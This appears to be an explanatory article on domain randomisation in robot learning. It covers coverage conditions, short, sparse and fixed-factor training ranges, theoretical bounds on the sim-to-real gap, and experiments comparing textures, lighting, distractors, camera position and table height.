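# Domain randomisation with too narrow a training range: what transfers and what fails

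## What is domain randomisation, and in what ways can a training range be too narrow?

Domain randomisation is a method for training computer vision models and robots in simulation. The simulator randomly varies the look of the scene between training examples, changing features such as the colour of the objects, the pattern on the table, the position of the lamp and the angle of the camera. With enough variation in training, a picture of a real table should be just another variation. The method's weak point is that somebody has to decide how far each feature may vary. If the real world varies more than the simulator did, the model or robot will meet conditions that its training didn't cover.

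### Simulated pictures

Robots learn from examples, and real examples take a lot of time and equipment to collect. In their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) cite the robot model RT-1, whose roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months to collect. A simulator produces images as fast as the hardware can render them. It also labels each one automatically, because the program already stores the exact position of each object, such as a cup.

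Rendered images do not look like camera images. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list some of the reasons in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Renderers built for speed assume an ideal pinhole camera, so they leave out lens flare, colour fringes and rolling-shutter distortion, and simplified 3D models lose fine surface texture and reflectance. *RoboRender* (2026), which presents a generator of realistic robot video, adds uniform lighting and unrealistic backgrounds. A model that works well in simulation therefore tends to do worse outside it, a loss of performance called the *sim-to-real gap*. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the difference between the simulator and the real world, because a model that is robust to that difference can succeed in the real world even if its simulator was inaccurate.

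Domain randomisation aims at that robustness. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the idea to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and then transferred the controller to a real robot. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to camera images. They hypothesised that with enough variability in simulation "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Robot studies from 2026 still routinely use the method.

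### The method, step by step

The designer first chooses *factors*, which are properties of the scene that can vary. NVIDIA's teaching material *Visual Domain Randomization* lists textures, colours, lighting and camera parameters as the usual ones. Many robot studies also vary the background and *distractors*, which are objects irrelevant to the task. Any property that keeps one value throughout training is a *fixed factor*, whether by choice or by oversight. Tobin and colleagues deliberately fixed the height of the table because they wanted to locate objects from a single uncalibrated camera, and a known height reduced the problem to two dimensions.

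Next, each varied factor gets a *randomised range*, the set of values from which the simulator draws, and a rule for drawing them. Designers differ a good deal here. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained a two-armed robot with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their ranges look like this beside those of 2017:

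| Factor | Tobin and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around the starting point | up to 1 cm from the normal mounting point |
| Camera angle | up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) off target | fixed |
| Textures | random colours, gradients and checks | a library of 11,000 surface images |
| Lighting | number, position, orientation and highlights of the lamps | colour, type, intensity and position |
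| Distractors | 0 to 10 simple geometric shapes | drawn from 731 objects in 147 categories |
| Table height | fixed | up to 3 cm above or below normal |

Neither column has the wider range in every respect. The older study varied the camera much more but did not vary the table at all. There is no accepted formula for setting these ranges, which He and Xu describe as still largely empirical. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled from 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures in simulation while keeping the camera close to its measured real position, and reports that these ranges were not extensively tuned.

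The simulator then draws a value for every factor, either once per attempt at the task or afresh for every frame. *DexMani* (2026), on a robot hand that rotates objects, changes object colour, light direction and camera position when the scene resets, and brightness, contrast and pixel noise with each frame. Some factors cannot safely change mid-movement. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, the cubes in a stack change size at every time step while their positions stay fixed, so they drift apart or cut into each other, and the stack appears to move by itself.

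The last step is to render the images and train the model on them. The correct answer, such as where the cup is or where the gripper should move, does not depend on the colour of the tablecloth, so the model has to find it under every colour. A *policy* is a model that maps what a robot or game-playing agent observes to its next action. It is usually measured by its *success rate*, the share of trials in which it completes the task. *Zero-shot transfer* means using the model in the real world with no further training on real data.

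### The objective, and the condition behind it

Write ξ for the complete description of one scene, with a value for every factor, and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the simulator draws it. In the formulation of Jin and colleagues, a model f with adjustable weights θ should minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\xi)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

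where x is an image, y the correct output for it and ℓ the penalty for missing y. The inner average runs over the images that one scene can produce, and the outer average over scenes. For robots that learn by trial and error, Muratore and colleagues give the same expression with reward in place of penalty, so that training maximises the average.

A scene with zero probability under p(ξ) contributes nothing to this formula. The model may still handle such a scene, but training doesn't optimise for it. Because the objective is an average, rare scenes also contribute little, so a model can fail on one scene in fifty and still reach a low loss.

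The method therefore depends on a *coverage condition*: the real world should lie within the set of scenes that the randomisation can produce. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) writes this as p(ξ_real) > 0, where ξ_real describes the real world. Jin and colleagues write it for images, as supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR). The support of a distribution is everything it can produce, so the randomised simulator should be able to render every image that the real camera can deliver.

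The condition p(ξ_real) > 0 is too weak if taken literally, because useful coverage requires training to include scenes like the real one in some quantity. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile kitchen robot, shifts the camera by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The density of a normal distribution is never zero, so a camera 15 cm out of place formally satisfies the condition, but a shift that large along a given axis occurs in fewer than one in a million training scenes.

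The condition is also too strong in one respect. A fast renderer that doesn't model a lens can't produce lens flare at any setting. *RoboRender* similarly criticises standard randomisation for widening the range of textures and colours without making the frames match real materials and lighting. Read strictly, the condition hardly ever holds for images, yet models still transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary. The condition works best when applied to the factors that matter to the task.

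A robot in use meets many scenes, although the expression ξ_real also suggests that reality is just one. The training range has to cover the whole *deployment distribution*, meaning the scenes the robot meets and how often it meets each one, including scenes with low winter sun or a new tablecloth. A laboratory can come close to a single scene. Leibovich and colleagues shaded the windows and used only artificial light so that every policy faced the same conditions.

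### Randomising without real data, adapting with it

Unlike the procedure described so far, domain adaptation requires data from the place where the robot will work. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) defines it as using data from both a source domain, where data is easy to generate, and a target domain, where data is scarce or costly, to make a model from the source domain work in the target domain. The method may alter simulated images to resemble real ones, or fine-tune the model's visual part on real recordings. Jin and colleagues leave adaptation out of their study because it needs real data, which zero-shot transfer rules out.

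Domain randomisation combines well with real data. He and Xu report on RCAN, a 2019 grasping system that learned to translate randomised images into one standard simulated view. With no real training data, it succeeded in 70% of real grasp attempts. Fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps raised that to 91%, comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real attempts. Other hybrids set the randomisation ranges automatically, using real measurements or the policy's own progress, whereas plain randomisation relies only on the designer's guess about deployment conditions.

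### Three ways for a range to be too narrow

The guess can go wrong in three ways, and they need different repairs.

A *short range* varies the right factor but doesn't reach the values found in deployment. For example, the table height varies by at most 3 cm in training, but the factory workbench is 8 cm higher. The fix is to widen the range.

A *sparse range* is wide enough but contains too few distinct samples. For example, the simulator may be able to paint a table in any colour or pattern, but the training set contains only a few hundred painted scenes. Tobin and colleagues found that their detector for objects on a table became markedly less accurate on real images when trained with fewer than 1,000 textures. With few samples, a model can fit each one separately and never learn what they have in common. More samples help only if they add new values of the property that is undersampled.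 Rendering the same few hundred scenes with the cup in ten times as many places adds no new textures.

The remaining case is a factor that is fixed in training but changes in deployment. For example, every training scene might have the same lamp in the same place, while the real room has a window. *VLK* (2026), on humanoid robots, reports a small simulated experiment of this kind, with varying light and camera positions. A walking policy succeeded in 90% of trials when both factors were randomised in training, 48% when only the camera was, and 41% with no randomisation. The experiment covers only one scene and one skill, but the 42-point gain from randomising lighting as well as the camera is hard to attribute to chance. The fix is to randomise the missing factor too, which requires someone to recognise that it could vary.

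A fixed factor differs from a short range in what the model can learn, even though it could be treated as a range of zero width. If the light varies even a little, the training data shows that shadows move while the right answer stays the same. Without that variation, a shadow can reliably indicate where the cup is. The shadow is then a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so when the scene changes.

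*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats width and number as separate choices, and it highlights combinations of factors. Suppose training varies friction while gravity stays normal, and varies gravity while friction stays normal. A test with low friction and low gravity then combines two values that each occurred in training, but never together. Most randomisation schemes avoid this by drawing every factor independently, as Muratore and colleagues note, so any combination can occur. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 possible scenes, so a set of 10,000 images covers at most a tenth of them, even if it samples each factor densely.

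### Tests inside and outside the range

An *in-range test* measures *interpolation*, a model's ability to handle new scenes drawn from the same ranges as the training scenes. An *out-of-range test* measures *extrapolation*, its ability to handle scenes with values, or whole factors, that the training ranges did not contain.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) separates in-range from out-of-range tests. Each of its simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, has three forms. The first keeps physical parameters at their defaults, the second draws them from an interval around the default, and the third draws them from two intervals, one on each side of the second form's interval. For an agent trained on the second form, testing on that form again is an in-range test, and testing on the third is an out-of-range test. Packer,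 Gao and colleagues meant the third form to represent unusual cases that no training set includes but a deployed system must handle, and their agents did worse on it.

A table height can clearly be outside the training range, but "outside" has no obvious meaning for wood grain because textures have no order or end points. For such factors, the 2021 *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* counts only the values sampled in training as inside the range, so any new texture requires extrapolation. The survey ranks this as the hardest kind of extrapolation, at which a policy trained from scratch by standard methods should not be expected to succeed. Current VLAs start from models pretrained on large collections of images and text, which should help, but not enough by itself. When Jin and colleagues trained their VLA on simulated scenes with no randomisation, its real-world success rates on five tasks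 ranged from 0% to 26%.

In-range tests take little extra work because the simulator that made the training scenes can also make the test scenes. They can reveal a sparse range if they use textures or objects held out of training. They cannot reveal a short range or a fixed factor, because the test scenes have the same limits and fixed values as the training scenes. To check for those problems, Jin and colleagues ran separate simulated trials that changed one factor at a time, using unseen textures, unseen distractors, shifted cameras, altered table heights and disturbed lighting, before testing the robot on a real table.

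## Why can random colours and textures prepare a model for images it has never seen?

A model trained to locate a cup will use any cue that predicts where the cup is. If a single lamp stands at the left end of the table, the cup looks brighter the further left it is, and brightness alone gives a decent estimate of its position. When the lamp's place and strength vary randomly from scene to scene, the same brightness can occur at any cup position, so any weight on brightness adds error and training reduces that weight. The cup's outline still predicts its position in every scene, so the model comes to rely on the outline.

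A model can cope with a tablecloth it has never seen if its output no longer depends on the tablecloth. But training reduces the model's reliance only on cues that varied, and the size of the reduction depends on how much they varied.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a model estimates the position y of an object along a table, in centimetres. The shape cue reads y + e, where e is a random error with mean zero and variance 1. The colour cue reads y + u, where u is the shift that the lighting adds to the colour reading. In training the simulator draws u uniformly from [−r, r], so r sets the width of the randomised range. The errors e and u are independent of each other and of y. The model puts weight w on colour and 1 − w on shape:

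$$\hat{y}=(1-w)(y+e)+w(y+u)$$

Because the weights sum to 1, y drops out of the error, which is (1 − w)e + wu. A uniform variable on [−r, r] has variance r²/3, so the mean squared error in training is

$$(1-w)^2+\frac{w^2r^2}{3}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on colour:

$$w^*=\frac{1}{1+r^2/3}$$

Substituting this back gives a mean squared error of 1 − w\*. The table lists root-mean-square errors in centimetres. Its last two columns show the errors when deployment lighting shifts the colour reading by a constant 3 cm or 6 cm.

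| Training range r | Weight on colour | In-range error | Error at u = 3 | Error at u = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed factor) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the second and fourth rows, the in-range tests favour the narrow range, with an error of 0.17 against 0.87 for the wide range. The order reverses in deployment at a shift of 3, where the narrow-range model's error is 2.9 and the wide-range model's is 1.06. Testing both models on the same scenes still favours the narrow range if the scenes come from that range, because the wide-range model's error there is 0.75. The two models perform equally well at a shift of about 0.8 cm, so the narrow range is the better choice if the lighting in use never moves the colour reading further than that. In-range tests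 can't show whether the lighting will stay within that limit.

A model trained with a range of 3 still has an error of 1.7 at a shift of 6, whereas a model that ignored colour would have an error of 1 at any shift. For large shifts the error is roughly w\* times the shift. A wider range reduces w\*, but no finite range makes it zero. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives a similar, more general result for robots that learn by trial and error. If rewards and movements change smoothly with the physical parameters, the worst-case error in the robot's estimate of its future reward grows at most in proportion to the distance between the training parameters and the real ones.

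Suppose we add a third cue, a shadow, whose reading shifts by at most 0.3 cm in training, while the colour reading varies over the full 3 cm. The best weights are inversely proportional to each cue's variance, which puts 96% on the shadow, 3% on shape and 1% on colour. The in-range error drops back to 0.17, but if the shadow reading shifts by 3 cm in deployment, the error is 2.9. The model gives almost no weight to colour, yet it is as fragile as it was with the narrow colour range.

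A neural network can do more than take a fixed weighted average, but training on the narrow range gives it no reason to drop the colour cue when the two readings disagree by 3 cm. The colour reading in that range is never wrong by more than 0.3 cm, so the estimator with the lowest possible training error always stays within 0.3 cm of it. At a shift of 3, that estimator is off by at least 2.7 cm. For r = 3, the same argument gives an error of at least 3 cm at a shift of 6, which is worse than the simple average's error. Real networks only approximate the optimum, so their errors could be larger or smaller than these figures, but extra capacity does not make up for a narrow training range.

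### Randomising as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe the mechanism in terms of cause and effect. In a set of photographs, cows might stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The country where a photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape predicts the animal without determining it. Moving a cow to a desert would break this link. That is an *intervention*, in which somebody sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes.

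Randomly recolouring the photographs can imitate an intervention, and Ilse and colleagues state exactly when. Write an image as x = f(h_d, h_y), where h_d stands for the features that come from the surroundings and h_y for those that come from the answer. A random change "aug" to the image then has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),h_y\big)$$

where do(h_d) means that somebody has set the surroundings at random. Altering the finished picture must have the same effect as altering the surroundings before taking it, with h_y untouched. A simulator meets this condition easily, since the program changes the lamp or the texture before it renders anything. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) separates the two methods at this point: domain randomisation can change the process that turns a scene into an image, and data augmentation can only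 change the image afterwards.

The condition fails if the randomisation misses part of h_d. Ilse and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten numerical features, five from the surroundings and five from the answer. They added strong noise to some or all of the surroundings features in training, then tested on data in which the surroundings no longer correlated with the answer. With noise on all five, the error matched that of a model that saw only the answer features. Noise on at least three was enough to beat ordinary training, even in some cases where the noise also spoiled useful features. The shadow example above is harsher because a single cue that was not randomised predicted the answer almost perfectly in training.

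The condition also fails if the range is too narrow. Ilse and colleagues took handwritten digits in three groups, rotated by 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and measured how well a classifier could recognise the group after training on randomly rotated images. The classifier was right 92.6% of the time with extra rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, 82.6% with up to 45 degrees, and 51.7% with rotations over the full circle. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. So a 15-degree range leaves nearly all the information about the original angle in the image, and a model that reads digits can still use it.

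A third experiment reproduces the two-cue trade-off on images. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, while the digit's shape agreed with it in 75% of each. An ordinary classifier reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on a test set where colour agreed with the label in only 10% of images. A classifier trained with random hues and small displacements reached 72.1% in training and 74.1% on the test set, close to the 75% possible from shape alone. As in the table, the safer model scored lower on the training distribution.

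Randomisation can also damage h_y, the features that identify the object. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Ilse and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Random colour changes raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%. Most of the gain came on black-and-white sketches, which have no colour, so a model has to rely on shape. Applying every transformation on their list, including rotations and flips, lowered the average to 58.8%. People and animals are usually upright in pictures, so orientation helps to identify them, and random rotation removes that cue. These results come from small networks in 2020, and the percentages carry over to larger networks less well than the reasoning does.

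### Invariance does not come automatically

A model can do well on many colours by learning a separate response to each, without learning to ignore colour. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this when they trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and randomised only the background colour. When the colours came from half of all possible red, green and blue mixtures, the agent's scores and its internal representations of otherwise identical scenes varied widely from one colour to the next. With a smaller set of colours the agent did better, but it still learned more slowly than one that saw only white.

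Slaoui and colleagues then trained another agent on the white background alone, with an added penalty

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\big\rVert^2$$

Here s is a frame, φ(s) the same frame recoloured, f_θ the agent's internal representation and λ the strength of the penalty. This agent scored consistently across the colours. The penalty trains the agent directly towards the goal of randomisation, whereas ordinary randomisation only rewards solutions that meet that goal, which training may or may not find.

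They also prove why consistency matters. Let K be the largest change in the agent's action probabilities per unit of change in the picture, taken over all the recolourings in the randomised set. The difference in expected total reward between two recolourings φ₁ and φ₂ is then at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. With the common value γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score. It does identify K as the quantity to reduce, and K plays the same part here as the weight on colour in the two-cue example. K describes only the recolourings in the set, however, and a colour outside it could produce any response.

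More recent evidence suggests the same holds for much larger models. Using a vision-language-action model, Jin and colleagues compared randomising the visual settings for every frame with randomising them once per attempt. Randomising every frame transferred better to the real robot, which they attribute to the model attending to the task objects rather than the background. One plausible reason is that a background that stays the same throughout a demonstration identifies it, so a large model can memorise which movements go with which background. Changing the background every frame removes that cue.

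### What the guarantees assume about the real world

The best-known theory of domain randomisation concerns physics. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator as a set of M environments that differ in properties such as friction. Each training episode picks one at random without telling the policy which. The policy has a memory, so it can work out from the first few movements which environment it is in. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward over the whole set, and that the real environment is a member of the set.

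Their sim-to-real gap is the reward that the best possible policy for the real environment would earn, minus the reward that the randomised policy earns there. For a task of H steps, the gap is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

The agent needs at most D steps, on average, to get from any state to any other. The worst possible gap is H, so if the gap grows with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on the square root of H in general. If the environments are clearly distinguishable, the gap grows only with a power of log H.

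D must be finite, which rules out tasks with irreversible mistakes, such as dropping a glass. Without this condition, the gap can be proportional to H. The bound is also weak at realistic sizes, so it is useful mainly for showing what the outcome depends on. With ten environments, D = 10 and the unstated constant taken as 1, it is below H only for tasks longer than about 1.7 million steps, roughly a day of continuous work at twenty decisions a second.

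The core of the proof starts with a policy whose gap is at most C in each of the M simulated environments. The randomised policy has the best average reward, so its gaps sum to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any single environment is also at most MC. This limit covers the real environment because the real environment is assumed to be one of the M. Without that assumption, the argument puts no limit on the real gap.

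Most simulators draw friction or mass from a continuous interval, which makes the set infinite. Chen and colleagues then replace membership with a requirement that training sometimes draws an environment close to the real one, and that performance changes smoothly in that neighbourhood. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}\le\frac{C}{\nu}+L\varepsilon$$

where ν is the probability of drawing an environment within distance ε of the real one, and L measures how fast performance changes inside that distance. Halving the share of training scenes that resemble deployment doubles the first term. For the kitchen robot with its camera 15 cm out of place, dividing by ν would multiply C by more than a million.

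Slaoui and colleagues point out that a robot should adjust its behaviour to physics, such as friction, and ignore appearance, so the part of the theory that relies on memory has little to do with colours and textures. The averaging argument does apply to images. If no loss is negative, the average loss in a group of scenes is at most the overall average divided by that group's share of training, so a small overall average means a small loss in any group that is common in training.

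Recent work has tightened these results, but they still depend on coverage. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, improve the bound for distinguishable environments by replacing the cube of log(MH) with log(MH). They mainly study a method that fits the randomised range to recordings from the real system, choosing the distribution of parameters under which the recorded movements are most likely. They prove that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, provided the simulator can represent the true system. If it can't, the method still converges, but to whichever setting explains the recordings best. If the recordings never test some property, for example because the robot never pushes anything heavy, the method cannot distinguish between settings that differ only in that property.

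In the ideal case of the theorem, the fitted range shrinks to a single point, which suits a robot whose joints and motors stay the same. It would work poorly for lighting, because the camera sees a different room every hour, and a range fitted to one afternoon's recordings would be as narrow as the one in the two-cue example. There is even less theory for zero-shot transfer in continuous control. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation need at least a finite list of actions, whereas most robots choose forces and speeds from a continuous scale.

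When the real system lies outside the set of simulated systems, transfer depends on how far outside it is. He and Xu describe a 2018 four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough. The researchers first had to build a better model of the motors, then randomise only what remained uncertain. The original simulator presumably misrepresented the motors in a way that no parameter setting could fix, so wider ranges would have added variation without correcting the error.

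Even a very small mismatch between simulation and reality can matter if the task has a hard safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, in which the profitable outcome is also the dangerous one. Suppose the first action leads to that outcome with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality, and the second with probability 0.50 in every simulator and 0.55 in reality. The safety limit allows a probability of up to 0.55. The randomised policy chooses the first action, which earns more and meets the limit in every simulator, but it breaks the limit in reality. The same failure can occur however small the mismatch is. All the simulators are wrong in the same direction, so changing how often each one appears in training has no effect.

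The same paper proves that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to the mismatch in the states that the policy visits. Nobody can measure that mismatch without real data, so As and colleagues estimate it from the disagreement between simulators. Several randomised simulators predict what happens next from the same state and action, and the action's penalty grows with the difference between their predictions. Policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits on two real robots with no real training data. But simulators that share a fixed factor can all make the same wrong prediction. The proof excludes that case by assuming a minimum spread in the predictions and a real system close to the simulated average.

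### Why mixing known scenes is easier than meeting new ones

Another line of theory studies what a model can learn from several separate training distributions, or *domains*, without a simulator. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation as testing on any mixture of the training domains. Suppose a model fails on 4% of scenes with wooden tables and 10% of scenes with white ones. Its failure rate on any mixture of the two is between 4% and 10%, so the worst mixture contains only the worst domain, which here is white tables.

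Their version of extrapolation lets some of the mixing weights fall slightly below zero while the total stays at 1. With a weight of 1.5 on white tables and −0.5 on wooden ones, the failure rate is 13%. This exaggerates a difference already in the training data, but the mixture still consists of wooden and white tables. No choice of weights produces a glass table. Nor does any produce a pale brown one, even though its colour lies between the other two and a designer who randomised colour as a range would count it as inside.

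Rosenfeld and colleagues study a repeated game in which an opponent picks a new test mixture each round and the learner may then retrain. They measure *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. For interpolation, the lowest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and ordinary training on the average loss achieves it. For extrapolation, it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Making the regret per round shrink towards zero in extrapolation is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

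Ordinary average-loss training, or a version with added noise, is therefore the best available strategy in both games. A cleverer training objective cannot make up for missing domains without a further assumption about how new scenes relate to old ones. The proofs assume that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. They also assume that the learner can retrain after each new domain, which a robot in zero-shot use cannot do.

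## Which visual factors matter most, and how many variants are enough?

The theory of domain randomisation assumes that training covers the scenes met in deployment. A designer with a limited rendering budget still has to choose between more tablecloths, more lamps and more camera positions, and only experiments can guide that choice. In the useful experiments, researchers train several models on simulated data that varies in different ways, then test them all on the same unseen scenes.

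### Counting textures

Tobin and colleagues ran an early set of such experiments in 2017. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric objects, including a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism, using only simulated images. Each detector had to locate its object on a table. They tested the detectors on 480 webcam photographs, 60 per object. The object stood alone in a third of the photographs, had other objects around it in another third, and was partly hidden by one of them in the rest. They did not control the lighting, and the robot, tape and loose cables were in view.

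The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm on the photographs, with the objects 70 to 105 cm from the camera, and 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Tobin and colleagues attributed this three- to fivefold difference to overfitting to the simulated images. The detectors were still accurate enough for a robot arm to find and pick up its target in 38 of 40 attempts in clutter.

One experiment tested how many textures the method needs by keeping the training set at 10,000 images, each with its own object positions and distractors, and changing only the number of texture schemes. Each scheme put a random texture on every surface and also had its own lighting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of texture from that of lighting. The error rose sharply with fewer than 1,000 schemes. With 1,000 schemes, a detector trained on 10,000 images did about as well as one trained on 1,000 images,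 so adding 9,000 images with new object positions but no new schemes helped very little.

The detectors broke down below 1,000 variants, but that does not show that 1,000 is enough. When every image had fresh textures and lighting, a network already trained on ordinary photographs was fairly accurate after 5,000 images and kept improving up to about 50,000.

Tobin and colleagues also removed one element at a time from a training set of 20,000 images. Without camera randomisation, the error for an object standing alone rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Without pixel noise it rose only to 1.4 cm, a negligible change. Leaving out distractors increased the error far more, but only on photographs with clutter. These results are old and come from a small network with a single task, but later studies with much larger models still examine which visual factors matter most and how many variants are enough.

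### Distractors and a colour shortcut

Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compared textures with distractors directly. Their networks estimated the position and orientation of four simple shapes from a single image. The first of five training sets had backgrounds in random solid colours, and the others added photographs as backgrounds, random textures, random distractors, or both textures and distractors. The test used 110 real photographs per object, with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter that included a cup, a book and a candle.

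Textures and distractors together gave the smallest error at every training-set size from 128 to 32,768 images. For estimating position, distractors alone did better than textures alone. Solid colours and photographic backgrounds did worst. The poor result for photographs is a little surprising, because they are more varied than any generated pattern.

The best model still failed in extreme clutter, in dark scenes, and when a distractor had the same colour as the target. The narrow range of target colours in training is a likely cause of the last failure. Alghonaim and Johns sampled the target's colour from within 10% of its real colour, so colour remained a reliable cue throughout training. Tobin and colleagues gave their targets random colours, and their detectors could find an object next to others of the same colour. The two studies used nearly the same network, which supports this explanation,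 although neither study tested it.

Current simulators can leave a similar gap on purpose. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), the simulator in which Jin and colleagues trained their two-armed robot, keeps distractors that resemble the target out of the training scenes to avoid confusing the policy. This is reasonable when a second cup would make the instruction "pick up the cup" ambiguous, but it also means that the policy never has to tell its cup from a similar object during training.

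### Ten times the textures, or a second factor

The clearest recent evidence on which kinds of variation matter comes from *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes DoorMan, a system that trains a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a door, open it and go through, using only a colour camera. The finished policy succeeded in 83% of real trials, compared with 80% for expert human operators who steered the same robot through a headset.

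They then retrained it with less visual variety and ran 120 trials per setting on unseen doors. The tests were apparently in simulation, with textures held out of training. The three kinds of door were a lever door that the robot pushes, a lever door that it pulls, and a door with a push bar. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What training varied | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar | Average |
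|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain grey surfaces) | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Solid colours and lighting | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 67.8 |
| 10% of the realistic materials | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 | 61.9 |
| 10% of the materials, and lighting | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| All of the materials | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 |
| All of the materials, and lighting | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 |

With a tenth of the materials, varying the lighting raised the average from 62% to 78%. With the lighting still varied, using all the materials raised it to 84%. Adding lighting as a second factor therefore raised the average nearly three times as much as the tenfold increase in materials. Solid colours with varied lighting did about as well as the full library of realistic materials under one fixed light.

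The gain from the larger library is also uncertain. With 120 trials and a success rate near 80%, a score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains of 3 to 8 points on single doors could be due to chance. Over all three doors, the 6-point gain is about twice its standard error. The lighting effect is much too large to be due to chance.

Xue and colleagues did not test solid colours under fixed lighting, so we can't tell from the table how much of the jump from 12% to 68% came from the colours and how much from the lights. The simulator varied the lighting by drawing from 5,233 dome-light images, each of which surrounds the scene with a different place and time of day. Changing the image changes both the light and the surroundings that the robot sees, so the lighting change that gained 16 points may have varied two factors.

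The pull-lever door lost the most without lighting randomisation, about 25 points regardless of the number of materials. The push bar lost between 1 and 8 points. Pulling a lever door is the longest of the three tasks, and the hand has to land on a small handle. A push bar spans much of the door, so a policy can still push it despite a small error in locating it.

*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of vision systems trained on computer-aided design models of factory parts, also distinguishes the number of synthetic images from their coverage.

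### Five factors on a real robot

Jin and colleagues tested factors one by one on a physical robot in more than 10,000 trials. Their policy was a vision-language-action model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They collected 100 simulated demonstrations per task for each training setting. The five tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles, one in each hand.

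The five factors were the background (table and wall surfaces), lighting, distractors, camera position and table height. The real tests started from a base condition with a white background, no lighting variation, familiar objects and no clutter. Jin and colleagues then changed one thing at a time: three tablecloths, three coloured lamp positions, new objects of the same type, or 2, 4 or 8 distractors. They ran 1,560 real trials for each trained setting. The table shows success in per cent. The last column averages the five tasks equally, while the others pool the trials, so the cup task counts double.

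| What training varied | Base condition | New tablecloth | New lamp | Distractors | Changed object | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Distractors | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Lighting | 22 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Background | 23 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Camera position | 34 | 17 | 26 | 13 | 22 | 21 |
| Table height | 42 | 24 | 32 | 15 | 29 | 27 |
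| All five | 51 | 38 | 45 | 25 | 41 | 38 |

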